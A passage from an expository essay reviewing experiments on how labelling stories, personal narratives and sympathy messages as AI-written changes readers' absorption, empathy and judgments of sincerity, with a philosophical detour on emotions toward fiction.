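Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, directly measured the fault-finding, which researchers call counterarguing, that readers do when they raise objections to a story while reading it. Their three preregistered experiments, with more than 2,000 people, used stories from earlier studies and versions that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, wrote from the descriptions in those studies. They presented both the human and the ChatGPT stories under human and AI labels, as Festor and colleagues did with break-up advice.

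They also measured story-consistent beliefs, or how much readers agree with the view of the world a story supports after reading it. For example, if a woman in the story regrets skipping a vaccine, the belief could be that vaccines are worth having.

Labeling a story as AI-written made readers less absorbed in it, more likely to argue against it mentally, and less likely to hold beliefs consistent with it, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality*. The actual author had a different effect from the label. Readers were less absorbed in GPT-4's versions than in the human ones in the second experiment, and about equally absorbed in the other two. They argued less with GPT-4's versions in the first and third experiments, and about as much in the second.

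The AI label made readers raise more objections, even though GPT-4's stories, if anything, gave them less to object to. This is good evidence that the label makes readers wary, because it separates their urge to find fault from the stories' actual faults. Chu and Liu think GPT-4's stories drew fewer objections because they were fluent and logically coherent.

In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), Chu says that people engrossed in a story often let down their defences. But in the first and third experiments, readers argued less with GPT-4's versions without becoming any more absorbed in them. Having fewer objections to a story evidently isn't enough to make readers more absorbed. Objecting may still make them less absorbed, and the explanation of the label's effect requires only that.

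*Your next favorite story won't be written by AI*, Chu and Liu's account of the results for general readers, says that the human stories were generally more absorbing across the three experiments. The abstract reports a difference in only one of the three. Both give the same finding about the label.

The result for beliefs doesn't seem to extend to arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that an AI label made messages about public policies, such as geoengineering and the importing of medicines, no less persuasive. One likely reason is that people can check an argument without caring who wrote it, whereas stories persuade partly because absorbed readers stop checking. If the label makes readers less absorbed, it should weaken a story's influence more than an argument's.

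### How absorbing AI's own stories are

In *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025), Messingschlager and Appel's group in Würzburg tested whether readers are less absorbed in an AI's stories than in people's when nobody mentions AI. They gave 100 German students 50 minutes each to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a set subject, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023 they gave the same 100 subjects to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. That November, 380 people read one story each and heard nothing about AI until the end.

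Readers found the students' stories slightly more absorbing than ChatGPT's, with average scores of 4.90 and 4.65 (d = 0.21). They enjoyed the two sets equally, and found them equally novel and thought-provoking. The difference in absorption was less than half the drop that the AI note caused for human-written stories in the German experiment. This comparison is rough because the stories were different, but it suggests that being told about AI reduced absorption more than GPT-3.5's prose did.

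Appel and colleagues traced the difference to personal pronouns. These made up 11.4 per cent of the words in the students' stories and 8.9 per cent in ChatGPT's, and the gap was widest for words like "I" and "me", which the students used about 13 times as often. Readers were more absorbed in stories with more pronouns, by 0.07 points for each extra percentage point. Multiplying this by the difference in pronoun use, which was 2.55 percentage points among the stories as people read them, gives

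2.55 × 0.07 = 0.18

or about 0.18 of the 0.25 points that separated the two sets. Stories with many pronouns probably have more dialogue and stay closer to one character's thoughts, and either of these could be what draws readers in. So it doesn't follow that adding pronouns to a dull story would help.

A habit of GPT-3.5 is not necessarily a lasting feature of machine writing, since a user can ask for a story in the first person and much better models have since appeared. Appel and colleagues report that the evidence on newer models conflicts. They cite a 2025 study by Raffloer and Green in which people enjoyed AI's romance and science fiction stories more than those of graduate students. Whatever readers expect of AI, its ability doesn't seem to be confined to science fiction.

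At the end of the experiment, Appel and colleagues asked readers how strongly they suspected that a computer program had written the story. On a scale from 1 to 7, suspicion averaged 4.52 for ChatGPT's stories and 4.23 for the students', so readers could hardly tell them apart and leaned very slightly towards thinking that even the students' stories came from a machine. Readers who were more suspicious had been less absorbed, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.18).

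Boredom may have led readers to believe that AI wrote the story, rather than the other way around. Nobody had mentioned AI while they were reading, and someone who found the story flat might well decide, when asked, that a machine must have written it.

### Weaker results from other label experiments

Two other experiments with the label found less of an effect than the Würzburg ones, although neither repeated them exactly. Todasco gave 254 people one of two vignettes of about 200 words, labelled as human-written, AI-written or not labelled at all. The labels made no reliable difference to enjoyment, creativity, originality or willingness to recommend the piece. But Todasco didn't measure absorption, and readers have little time to become absorbed in 200 words. With only about 85 readers in each group, the experiment would also probably have missed a penalty of the size Raj and colleagues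 found (d = 0.25).

In the other experiment, Rachel Son and colleagues asked about something close to absorption. They showed scripts to 260 American adults in May 2023. The Institute for Public Relations reports that people's understanding, focus and emotional engagement were much the same for a human's script and a "bot" script, but that they enjoyed a script more when they thought a person had written it. University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?* suggests that a label alone may not be enough to change how engaged people are, and that it might take a robot's body or voice.

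If half of these people saw each label, the study would very probably have detected an effect as large as the one in Würzburg (d = 0.45), but it would have missed an effect of 0.25 about half the time. Scripts may also be poorly suited to testing absorption, because they are mostly dialogue and stage directions and leave readers to imagine nearly everything else. Even so, the results are the opposite of those in Appel and colleagues' experiment, where ChatGPT's stories were less absorbing but no less enjoyable. Here, labeling the scripts as AI-written made them less enjoyable, but people reported following them just as closely.

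## Personal stories and empathy with the person telling them

A magazine could print the tide-table story as fiction, and no reader would feel cheated on learning that Helen Marsh's father is alive. If she posted the same three sentences on a forum for bereaved people, strangers would tell her how sorry they were. They would be responding to her claim that these things happened to her, which fiction writers don't make about their stories.

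If an AI wrote the post, that claim is false, because there was no father and no car. Readers who don't know about the AI will still believe it. Once they know, they have nobody to feel sorry for, because the "I" who stood in the road doesn't refer to anyone. If empathy depends on believing that the person is real, an AI label should weaken readers' response to a personal story much more than their response to a short story.

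### Swapping stories with a language model

Shen and colleagues measured empathy with this kind of narrator in June 2023. Each of their 985 participants first wrote at least 500 characters about an important moment in their own life. They then read two stories, one by a person and one by GPT-3.5, and answered seven questions from the State Empathy Scale about each.

The researchers asked the model for "a story from your own life". One participant wrote about abdominal pain and the relief of finally getting a diagnosis. The model's matching story began, "I remember the first time I felt a strange pain in my chest".

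The human stories came from a collection of 1,568, and the program picked one whose narrator seemed likely to empathise with the participant. In two of the four studies, it picked the AI's story the same way from stories the model had written earlier. In the other two, the model wrote a new story in reply to the participant's own. In one study of each kind, participants learned who had written each story before rating it.

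| AI's story | Told who wrote each story? | Readers | Empathy with human narrator | Empathy with AI narrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From stock | No | 299 | 4.01 | 3.83 |
| From stock | Yes | 197 | 4.10 | 3.62 |
| Written in reply | No | 300 | 3.96 | 4.30 |
| Written in reply | Yes | 189 | 3.93 | 4.02 |

Readers who knew about the AI felt less empathy with its stories than readers who didn't. The difference was 0.21 points when the stories came from an existing set (d = 0.27) and 0.28 points when the model wrote them in reply (d = 0.40). Knowing about the AI barely changed readers' empathy with the human stories.

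These differences are between separate studies. Shen and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to be told or not told, so the groups could have differed in other ways. The human stories offer a partial check, because a group of less empathetic people should have given lower ratings to both kinds of story. Subtracting the change for human stories from the change for AI stories gives

stock: (3.62 − 3.83) − (4.10 − 4.01) = −0.30

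written in reply: (4.02 − 4.30) − (3.93 − 3.96) = −0.25

so the drop doesn't seem to come from a colder set of readers. But everyone who knew about the AI read a story by a person and a story by a machine in the same session, which invites comparison. Someone who came across an AI's story on its own might not mark it down as much.

The drop is also not unusually large. The two values of d fall between Raj and colleagues' average for ratings (0.25) and Messingschlager and Appel's German result for absorption (0.45). The comparison is rough because the questionnaires differ, but it doesn't suggest that the drop is much larger for personal stories than for fiction. Raj and colleagues also found no firm evidence of such a difference when they compared first-person and third-person texts.

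Readers' empathy depended more on what the AI wrote about than on whether they knew an AI had written it. When the AI wrote its story in reply to the reader's own, empathy with its narrator rose by 0.47 points among readers who didn't know about the AI and by 0.40 among those who did. As a result, readers who knew about the AI empathised with its invented narrator about as much as with a real person (4.02 and 3.93). The real person, though, had written without knowing anything about the reader. A human who had read the reader's story and replied to it might have scored higher than either.

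Readers also explained their ratings in their own words. In the studies where the model wrote in reply, the narrator's emotions made up 35 per cent of the reasons people gave when they didn't know about the AI, and 23 per cent when they did. Authenticity's share of the reasons rose from 5 to 11 per cent. One reader felt "less connected to the story because I know it's not real".

These doubts may have lowered the empathy scores directly if the seven questions included the State Empathy Scale's item on whether the narrator's emotions are genuine. A drop of 1.5 points on that item alone would lower the seven-question average by 0.21 points.

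### Why informed readers seemed more willing to empathise

One of Shen and colleagues' results appears to contradict the rest. At the end of each study, participants rated how their empathy would change if an AI had written the stories they had read, from 1 ("a lot less") to 4 ("a lot more"). People who had known about the AI averaged 2.14 and 2.18 in the two studies, compared with 1.82 and 1.88 for those who hadn't. Shen and colleagues conclude that being open about the author makes people more willing to empathise with AI stories, perhaps because it builds trust.

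But the midpoint of the scale is 2.5, so all four groups expected to empathise less with AI stories. The informed groups expected a smaller drop in empathy than the others.

The informed readers also had less to adjust to, because they already knew that an AI had written one of the two stories and had taken this into account when they rated it. The others had just read two stories that they may well have believed, and now had to imagine that neither narrator existed. Some informed readers may also have discovered that they could feel for an AI's narrator, which would be closer to what Shen and colleagues have in mind. Answers to the question can't show which of these explanations is right.

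People are not very good at predicting how information about a story would change their emotional response to it. In one experiment, readers of a tragic story said they would have felt much sadder if they had known it was true. But when researchers told some readers that the story was real and others that it was fiction, both groups felt sad.

### Stories assembled from real people's comments

An AI's personal story can also draw on real events. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* describes a large American school district that was redrawing its school zones. Parents, students and staff had sent in thousands of comments, 2,480 of which described personal experiences. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to combine three to five comments on a theme into a story with a single narrator. Human reviewers edited or threw out many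 of these stories, leaving 124. Much of what each story described had happened, but to different people, and one resident called the result "an avatar parent".

The researchers then ran an experiment with 198 parents recruited online from across the United States. Each parent read four stories about diversity in schools. Some read versions made up mostly of experiences, some mostly of opinions, and some a mixture of the two. Another group read the residents' own comments, lightly edited. The researchers didn't mention AI until after the parents had rated the stories.

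On a five-point scale, respect for the narrator's perspective averaged 3.72 for the stories about experiences and 3.29 for those about opinions. Trust averaged 3.64 and 3.26, respectively. Readers trusted the AI's stories about experiences roughly a third of a point more than the residents' own words.

Experience seems to give a speaker a right to be heard on a subject. Anyone can reject a parent's view that new school zones are a bad idea, but if she says that her son spends three hours a day on the bus, she knows something her listeners don't, and it would be odd for them to contradict her. In interviews, residents who strongly opposed a narrator's conclusions often still accepted that the events were real.

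An AI has no experience as a parent, so learning that AI wrote a story should bother readers most when the story depended on that experience. The parents' comments after the disclosure fit this. Many said it made no difference, but some were upset, especially those who had read stories about experiences or stories that mixed experiences with opinions. "I feel I have been scammed," one wrote. Another disliked it when AI "pretends to be a human and shares human experiences". Parents who had read mostly opinions had less reason to object, since the quality of an argument about school zones doesn't depend on who wrote it. However, the researchers didn't ask for new ratings after the disclosure, so the comments can't show how much trust the stories lost.

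Parents who had read the residents' own comments learned that AI had *not* written them. More than a quarter had suspected that it had. Several said the comments now meant more to them, and one called them "actual experiences you can consider and relate to". So knowing that a real person is speaking may strengthen people's response, in addition to the weakening effect of an AI label.

The researchers also interviewed 21 people from the district, who read two of the stories before learning how they were made. Only five criticised the use of AI, all mildly. The interviewees may have been more polite than the parents, who were typing anonymously. But they also knew that their neighbours had sent in far more comments than anyone could read, and that each story linked to the comments behind it. For them, the narrator's authority to tell the stories came from real people in the district.

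That only works if the links are right, but when members of the research team checked 20 of the AI's stories, they judged the citations correct 55 per cent of the time. Few visitors to the district's website would have noticed, because only 12 per cent of those who stayed for more than a few seconds opened any citations.

More recent work also suggests that the claim to have lived through something matters more than the word "I". Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues (2026), in *First- or Third-Person*, had people read or listen to a novella with either a first-person or a third-person narrator. The type of narrator made no difference to social emotions such as empathy. The novella was fiction in both versions, so even the first-person narrator was not presented as a real person, and the experiment did not test AI labels.

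In the experiment by Nakano and colleagues, learning that an author had used AI hurt the author's reputation most in social and emotional writing. But readers were rating the person who had presented the text as their own, so some of the drop could be disapproval of that person for using AI. The experiment doesn't show that readers felt less for whoever the text was about.

### How people can pity someone who doesn't exist

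One reader in Shen and colleagues' study couldn't accept an AI's story as genuine, but added that "as a work of fiction I can immerse myself in it". This seems sensible, although philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether it makes sense to respond emotionally to what we know is fiction.

Colin Radford started the argument in 1975, in the first half of *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?* He imagines having a drink with a man who tells a harrowing story about his sister. The story upsets the listener, but then the man says he has no sister and made it up. According to Radford, the listener can no longer feel harrowed, and may be embarrassed at having fallen for it. Radford concludes that people can be moved by someone's suffering only if they believe that someone has suffered, or is likely to.

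Yet people cry over Anna Karenina, the heroine of Tolstoy's novel, while knowing perfectly well that she never lived. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* sets out the puzzle as three statements that can't all be true:

1. People have genuine emotions about fiction.
2. They don't believe that fictional characters exist.
3. People can only have genuine emotions about things they believe to exist.

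Radford considers several solutions and rejects them. Readers might forget for a while that the character isn't real, but then a theatre audience would try to stop the fight in which Mercutio dies in *Romeo and Juliet*. Readers might instead be crying for real people who have suffered as Anna did. Radford grants that this is partly right, but insists that "We weep for her". He concludes that the reaction is natural but incoherent, and compares it to the little jump a tennis player gives to lift a shot that is heading into the net.

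Most later philosophers have tried to avoid this conclusion by giving up one of the three statements. Kendall Walton gives up the first, arguing that reading a novel is like a child's game of make-believe and that what the reader feels for Anna is part of the game rather than ordinary pity. But it feels very much like ordinary pity. Stacie Friend (2022) argues that there is no clear line between the two in intensity, effect on the body or whether they lead to action.

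A more popular choice is to reject the third claim, that emotion requires belief. Noël Carroll and Peter Lamarque hold that a thought can cause an emotion even if the thinker doesn't believe it. People can frighten themselves by imagining a fall from a balcony while standing safely behind its railing. On this view, a novel can make readers cry by making them think vividly about a woman in despair, and a story written by an AI could do the same.

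But if the thought of the sister is enough to cause sadness, this reply has to explain why the listener's sadness stops when the man in the bar confesses. The listener can still think about her as vividly as before.

Michael Weston's reply, in the second half of the 1975 paper, suggests an answer. People who read a novel or watch a play never take it for a report, so they don't consider whether to believe it and have no false belief to give up later. The listener in the bar thought the man was giving a report and felt sad for a particular woman. That sadness lost its object when the listener found out she didn't exist, and he now also had a reason to be annoyed with the man.

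So a story's effect should depend on what readers think it is and when they learn what it is. Radford notes that if the man announces beforehand that he is going to tell a story, the listener might leave, but may also "stay and be moved". The two studies fit this fairly well. Shen and colleagues' readers knew about the AI before they rated its story, and they kept most of their empathy. The parents in the civic study found out afterwards, and some of them felt scammed. The match is only suggestive, because one study used ratings and the other used written comments. It also doesn't settle whether readers are right to feel less for an AI's narrator.

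### Calling the same story fact or fiction

If a vivid thought is enough to move people, telling them that a story is invented shouldn't greatly weaken their feelings. Researchers have tested this in several experiments by giving everyone the same material and changing only whether it was presented as true.

*Buffering effect of fiction on negative emotions* (Iosifyan and Wolfe, 2024) describes two experiments on whether people react more strongly to events they believe are real. In 2009, Thalia Goldstein showed people film clips and told them the clips were either fictional or based on fact. Their emotional reactions hardly differed. But the clips all came from feature films, so even the people who thought the events were real knew they were watching actors. In 2016, Marco Sperduti's team used YouTube videos, which could more easily pass for either real or fictional. People reported stronger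 emotions, especially unpleasant ones, when they thought a video was real. Yet the electrical activity of their skin, which rises with emotional arousal, was the same whether they thought the video was real or fictional.

Time to think may also matter. In another experiment, people who knew that a sad film was fictional felt less sad, but only when breaks in the film gave them time to reflect that it wasn't true. If AI labels work the same way, they should weaken the emotional response more in readers who pause over the byline than in readers who stay absorbed in the story.

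Whether a story is true seems to affect readers' opinions of it more reliably than their feelings. *Amazing but true* (2014) found that readers preferred stories presented as non-fiction, though they also preferred ones written in the style of fiction. In *Fact or Fiction*, Argo, Zhu and Dahl (2008) found that highly empathetic people rated emotional stories more favourably when the stories were supposed to be real, while less empathetic people mostly didn't care. An average across all readers could therefore hide a strong reaction among the most empathetic. If AI labels follow the same pattern, they would lower ratings most among those readers.

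Readers learn from either a fiction label or an AI label that the narrator's experiences didn't happen. From an AI label, they also learn that no person imagined those experiences. Fiction labels have small and uneven effects on feeling, so the untruth of the events probably doesn't explain all of the drop that Shen and colleagues found. The rest could come from the missing author or from low expectations of AI writing. An experiment could separate these effects by giving readers the same first-person story labeled as a woman's memoir, as her short story, or as a short story by an AI. Comparing the memoir with her short story would show how much the truth matters, and comparing the two short stories would show how much the author matters.

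### When a true story turns out to be false

In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion* (2012), Appel and Maleckar tested whether readers respond differently to fiction and to lies. They divided 186 participants into four groups. Three groups read the same story, introduced as non-fiction, as fiction or as a fake, meaning that its author had passed off invented events as true. The fourth group read an unrelated story.

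The story changed readers' beliefs under all three descriptions, even when they were told it was fake. But readers were more absorbed when it was described as fiction than as fake, and a mediation analysis suggested that this absorption made the fiction more persuasive. Since the events were equally untrue in both cases, readers were apparently put off by the attempt to deceive them.

Appel and Maleckar's experiment may be the best guide to how people would react to different kinds of AI story. A story openly presented as an AI's fiction involves no false claim, but the same story posted on a forum for bereaved people under the name Helen Marsh is a fake. If readers respond as they did in the experiment, they should find it harder to lose themselves in the fake, even though the words and the author are the same. However, the readers in the experiment knew about the deception before they started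 reading, so it didn't test what happens when people come to care about a narrator and then find out.

Readers of false memoirs have been moved by a story and then learned that it was untrue. James Frey's *A Million Little Pieces* (2003) told the story of his recovery from addiction, and became a huge success in 2005 after Oprah Winfrey recommended it on television. In January 2006 the website The Smoking Gun showed that Frey had invented or exaggerated important parts, including a jail term of about three months. Winfrey at first defended the book, saying that its message of redemption still meant something to her. Two weeks later she told Frey on her programme that she felt "duped". Radford had used the same word in 1975 for people who cry over an account and then learn that it is false.

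Most readers don't seem to have been as angry, or not angry enough to act. When the publisher later offered refunds, fewer than 2,000 of the millions who had bought the book asked for one. But a refund was only the price of a book and took some paperwork to claim, so the low number is weak evidence of how readers felt.

A second case shows that sympathy can outlast the discovery that a memoir is false. *Fragments* (1995), by Binjamin Wilkomirski, described a small boy's survival in Nazi concentration camps. In 1998 the journalist Daniel Ganzfried revealed that Wilkomirski was born Bruno Grosjean in Switzerland and spent the war there. The publisher withdrew the book. Yet Israel Gutman, a historian who survived Auschwitz, said that Wilkomirski's pain was authentic because he had lived the story deeply in his mind.

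Gutman no longer believed the boy was real, but he could still feel for the man who had imagined being him. A reader who discovers that an AI wrote a memoir can't feel for its author in this way unless they think the AI feels something. They could instead feel for the people whose lives went into the story, as the residents of the school district did, but only if they can find out who those people were.

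## Sincerity in messages of sympathy, support and affection

Suppose Helen Marsh has lost her father, and an old friend sends her a card that says "I'm so sorry about your dad. I'm thinking of you." Helen learns from the card that her friend was sad for her and took the trouble to write, even though she learns almost nothing from the wording, which is the same in thousands of other cards.

A sympathy card only works if the recipient believes the sender means it, whereas a reader can love a short story without caring whether its author felt anything. Perceived sincerity is how far the audience believes that the writer has the feelings the words express. An AI label could lower perceived sincerity even if the sender is as sad as the card suggests, because people who are grieving can also ask ChatGPT for help with the words.

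One explanation comes from signalling theory in economics, which holds that a signal is more believable when it is more costly to send. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, apply this to personal messages, arguing that a signal seems costly if it is hard to fake, the recipient can check it, and the sender gave something up to send it. A handwritten apology meets all three conditions better than a text message. Chatbots weaken all three, since anyone can now produce a tender, detailed letter in seconds and the recipient can't tell that a chatbot wrote it.

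If that explanation is complete, the only effect of AI writing the card should be that Helen learns less about her friend from it. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, report that people see messages labelled as AI-assisted as a weaker guide to the sender's moral character. But Helen could also take the card as a sign that her friend wouldn't spend two minutes writing one, and so think less of the friend than if no card had come.

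### A note to a woman in hospital

Dorigoni and Giardino (2025), in *The illusion of empathy*, told 120 people about a woman called Anna, who was in hospital either because she had just had her first baby or because she was dying. Her friend Roberta had sent flowers with a short printed note wishing Anna strength and love. Participants rated the note from 1 to 5 for creativity, authenticity and respect. They then learned that Roberta had written it herself, had used ChatGPT, or had asked the florist to write it (40 participants each), and rated it again. The table shows the average ratings before and after participants learned who wrote the note.

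| Who wrote the note | Creativity | Authenticity | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberta | 2.50 → 2.98 | 3.83 → 4.35 | 4.42 → 4.22 |
| ChatGPT | 2.55 → 2.30 | 3.78 → 2.08 | 4.42 → 3.40 |
| The florist | 2.68 → 2.65 | 3.80 → 2.15 | 4.35 → 3.60 |

Ratings of authenticity fell by 1.70 points and ratings of respect by 1.02 when people learned that ChatGPT had written the note. The drop in creativity ratings was small enough to be due to chance, so people seem to have thought the writing was about as good as before.

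The florist's results were nearly as bad. Dorigoni and Giardino say ChatGPT caused the steepest declines, but authenticity fell only 0.05 points more with ChatGPT than with the florist, and they found no reliable difference between the two on any rating. Most of the decline therefore came from Roberta not having written the note herself, since a florist's feelings about Anna are no substitute for her friend's.

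It may also matter that the note was signed "With love, Roberta" and looked like her own words. People accept shop-bought cards with a printed verse because they can see that the sender didn't write it. If people were bothered because the note looked like Roberta's own words, they should mind less when the sender says where the words came from. In line with this, *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people preferred open use of AI to secret use when they compared the two directly.

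The size of these drops is less certain than their direction. Participants rated the same note twice and learned one new fact in between, which strongly suggested to them that the fact should change their answer. Even confirming that Roberta wrote the note raised its authenticity rating by half a point, although participants had known from the start that it came from her. They were also judging a note to an imaginary stranger, and a real person in Anna's place might have been more forgiving or much more hurt.

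### Letters that AI wrote in part

Many people write part of a letter themselves and let AI do the rest. To imitate this in their Japanese experiment, Nakano and colleagues varied the share of a text that AI had supposedly written or edited, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They highlighted randomly chosen sentences to match that share.

The larger the share, the further the author's ratings fell, for competence and likability as well as for trustworthiness and caring. The type of writing mattered too. The personal messages were an email to a long-lost friend, a thank-you letter and a letter to a friend in hospital. For these, likability fell by 3.8 points more than it did for descriptive texts such as an encyclopedia entry. That was the total over seven questions, so the extra fall per question was

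3.8 / 7 = 0.54

or about half a point on a seven-point scale. Competence showed the opposite pattern and fell less for the personal messages. Nakano and colleagues describe this as AI boosting the author's perceived competence, but it is a boost only in comparison with descriptive texts, where competence fell the most. Readers of the personal messages mainly thought the author was less likeable and less caring.

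Nakano and colleagues also sorted 929 comments in which readers explained their ratings. In 103 of them, readers complained that the author had put in too little effort or had too little control over the text. One wrote that using AI "gives the impression of just being lazy". Another, who thought AI had written 30 per cent of a reflective piece, felt that "the author's own intention came through a bit less". Three-quarters of these complaints came from readers who had seen an AI share of 50 per cent or more.

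But only 10 of the 103 were about the personal messages. Readers of these messages more often objected that AI had no place in such a letter (29 comments) or that the letter had lost its warmth (22). One reader of the hospital letter "just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice". Another comment, on an apology, doubted "whether it's truly sincere" even with an AI share of 10 per cent.

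Another 132 comments called the writing mechanical or unnatural. Since GPT-4o wrote every sentence and the highlighting was random, the highlighted sentences should have been no stiffer than the rest. Some of these readers may have noticed stiffness throughout the text, but others probably saw it because the label led them to expect it.

Labels that vaguely credit both a human and AI seem to do as much harm as labels that name only AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, credited the same advice to a human, to AI, or to both together. People found it less empathic under the AI label than under the human one (d = 0.27), and the joint label had nearly the same effect (d = 0.26). Raj and colleagues found the same with stories. In Nakano and colleagues' study, by contrast, readers could see which sentences the AI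 had supposedly touched, and they were more lenient when there were only a few.

What the AI did also matters. Zhu and Molnar describe a 2023 study by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had used AI. The harm was smaller when the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. Dolan (2025) similarly reports that managers seemed less sincere and caring when they relied heavily on AI for their emails.

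### When the AI replies as itself

In the experiments on Roberta's note and the letters, a person passes off an AI's words as their own. Chatbots also comfort people directly. This involves no such pretense, but most people believe that a chatbot doesn't feel sorry for the person it comforts.

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from another person or from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Each reply was labelled, sometimes falsely, as coming from a human or an AI. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but the AI label made them feel less heard. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova and colleagues, 2025) reports that these two effects cancelled out when the labels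 were true, so people felt equally heard by the AI and by the humans.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but some were labelled as human. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience, then read a GPT-4 reply supposedly written by either another participant or an AI. Those who thought it came from a person found it more empathic (d = 0.34). Across the studies, replies credited to people also left recipients with more positive emotions and fewer negative ones.

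Better models don't seem to have removed this effect. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 272 participants gave the replies an average of 9.15 out of 10 for empathy under the human label and 8.46 under the AI label (d = 0.47). People who thought an AI had written the reply still rated it as very empathic.

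Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human, and many chose to wait. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, some waited just so that a human would read what they had written, even though they would get no reply. They seem to have wanted somebody to know what had happened to them, since they can't have been hoping for better wording. Helen gets some of this from her friend's card too.

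### Why two experiments found little bias

Festor and colleagues say that their 2026 experiments with break-up advice challenge these findings. Readers rated their satisfaction with the advice and three kinds of empathy: whether the author seemed to detect the friend's emotions (cognitive), share them (emotional) and want to engage with the friend (motivational). In the first experiment, the AI label made no reliable difference to any of these. In the second, where the label was much harder to miss, it lowered the rating for emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08 out of 5 but had no reliable effect on the other two kinds.

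However, Festor and colleagues counted a difference as reliable only if chance would produce one that large less than 1 time in 100. By the 1-in-20 standard most psychologists use, the label also reliably affected cognitive empathy (p = 0.04) and motivational empathy (p = 0.012) in the second experiment. Satisfaction fell in that experiment too (d = 0.26), by not much less than the effect in Rubin and colleagues' first study. So the two teams' results are closer than their conclusions suggest.

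Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the kind of empathy involved. In one set of studies, Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that stressed understanding, shared feeling or care. People found the replies that stressed shared feeling or care more empathic when they were labelled as human, but the label made almost no difference to those that stressed understanding. Zhao found a similar pattern when people rated the three kinds of empathy separately. This fits the research on mind perception, since people who think a machine can recognise sadness but not feel it have a reason to mark down "my heart aches for you" but not "I can see how hard this is".

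Festor and colleagues' result for emotional empathy fits this explanation, but the drop was surprisingly small. Readers who believed an AI wrote the advice still rated it 3.08 on whether its author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations". Few of them can have thought that an AI had been through a break-up, so they may have been rating how the advice sounded, regardless of who they thought wrote it.

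Whether the message is meant for the reader could matter as well. Participants in the studies by Yin, Jia and Wakslak and by Rubin and colleagues had just shared something painful of their own and were reading a reply to it. Festor and colleagues' readers were judging advice meant for somebody else, so they had less reason to care whether the author felt anything. Ovsyannikova and colleagues likewise found that onlookers rated AI's replies as more compassionate than people's, even when they knew which replies came from AI.

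But Dorigoni and Giardino's participants were onlookers too, and their authenticity ratings fell by almost half. They had first believed that a close friend wrote the note, whereas the break-up advice came from an anonymous author who had never claimed to care about anyone in particular. Onlookers may mind AI much more when it replaces someone who should have written the message. Researchers could isolate the effect of the reader's position by showing the same reply, with the same label, to the person who asked for help and to an onlooker.

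### Most people don't suspect AI

Outside experiments, messages rarely come with a label saying whether AI wrote them, so Zhu and Molnar wanted to know what people assume when they aren't told. In late 2024, they asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. For some it was a thank-you message from a close friend, and for others it was a job application or feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all the emails.

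One group learned that Alex had written every word and another that Alex had sent an AI's text without changing it. A third group learned that either was possible, and a fourth heard nothing about AI. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincere, friendly and intelligent. Zhu and Molnar put the ratings on a common scale where 0 is the average:

| What people knew | Impression of Alex |
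|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

The gap between the human and AI labels is very large (d = 1.69). If we randomly picked one person who thought Alex wrote the email and one who thought AI did, the first would have a better impression of Alex about 88 times in 100. The equivalent figure for Raj and colleagues' stories was 57. The comparison is imperfect because these participants rated the sender, while Raj and colleagues' readers rated the text. But it suggests that people mind far more when somebody they know has AI write a personal message than when AI writes a story.

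Participants' comments also show that many of them thought worse of Alex for using AI to write the email, rather than just learning less about Alex from it. One called Alex "lazy and insincere". Another said they would be "very upset and hurt that Alex didn't even take the time" to say thank you in person.

People who heard nothing about AI thought as highly of Alex as those who were sure Alex had written the email. In this case, then, the gap arose because the AI label lowered people's opinion of Alex, not because the human label raised it. Participants did rate Roberta's note as more authentic after confirmation that she wrote it, but they had been prompted to think about authorship and rate the note again.

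The third group's answers make it possible to estimate how suspicious people are once someone raises the possibility of AI. If their impression was a weighted average of the impressions of people who knew for certain, the weight on AI was

(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) = 0.20

so they acted as if there was about a one in five chance that AI wrote the email. That may not be naive. Although 46 per cent of participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks, many of them had probably used it only for editing. The people who heard nothing about AI are the more striking case, because they acted as if there was no chance at all.

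Using AI themselves doesn't make people more suspicious of the messages they receive. In The Conversation, Molnar describes two experiments with more than 1,300 people in total, in which frequent users of AI were slightly more forgiving when they knew that AI had written a message. When they didn't know its origin, they assumed, like other people, that a person had written it. Yet people expect others to use AI for their messages more than they would themselves, according to Setionago. Apparently they know that the practice is common but don't think of it when they receive a kind message.

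Senders who use AI therefore have good reason to keep quiet about it. If people become more suspicious, senders who write their own messages will suffer too. Rubin and colleagues found that the more people suspected AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, the less empathic they found it. By Zhu and Molnar's formula, if people thought an unlabelled email was as likely to come from AI as from its sender, their impression of Alex would average

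0.5 × 0.39 + 0.5 × (−0.94) = −0.28

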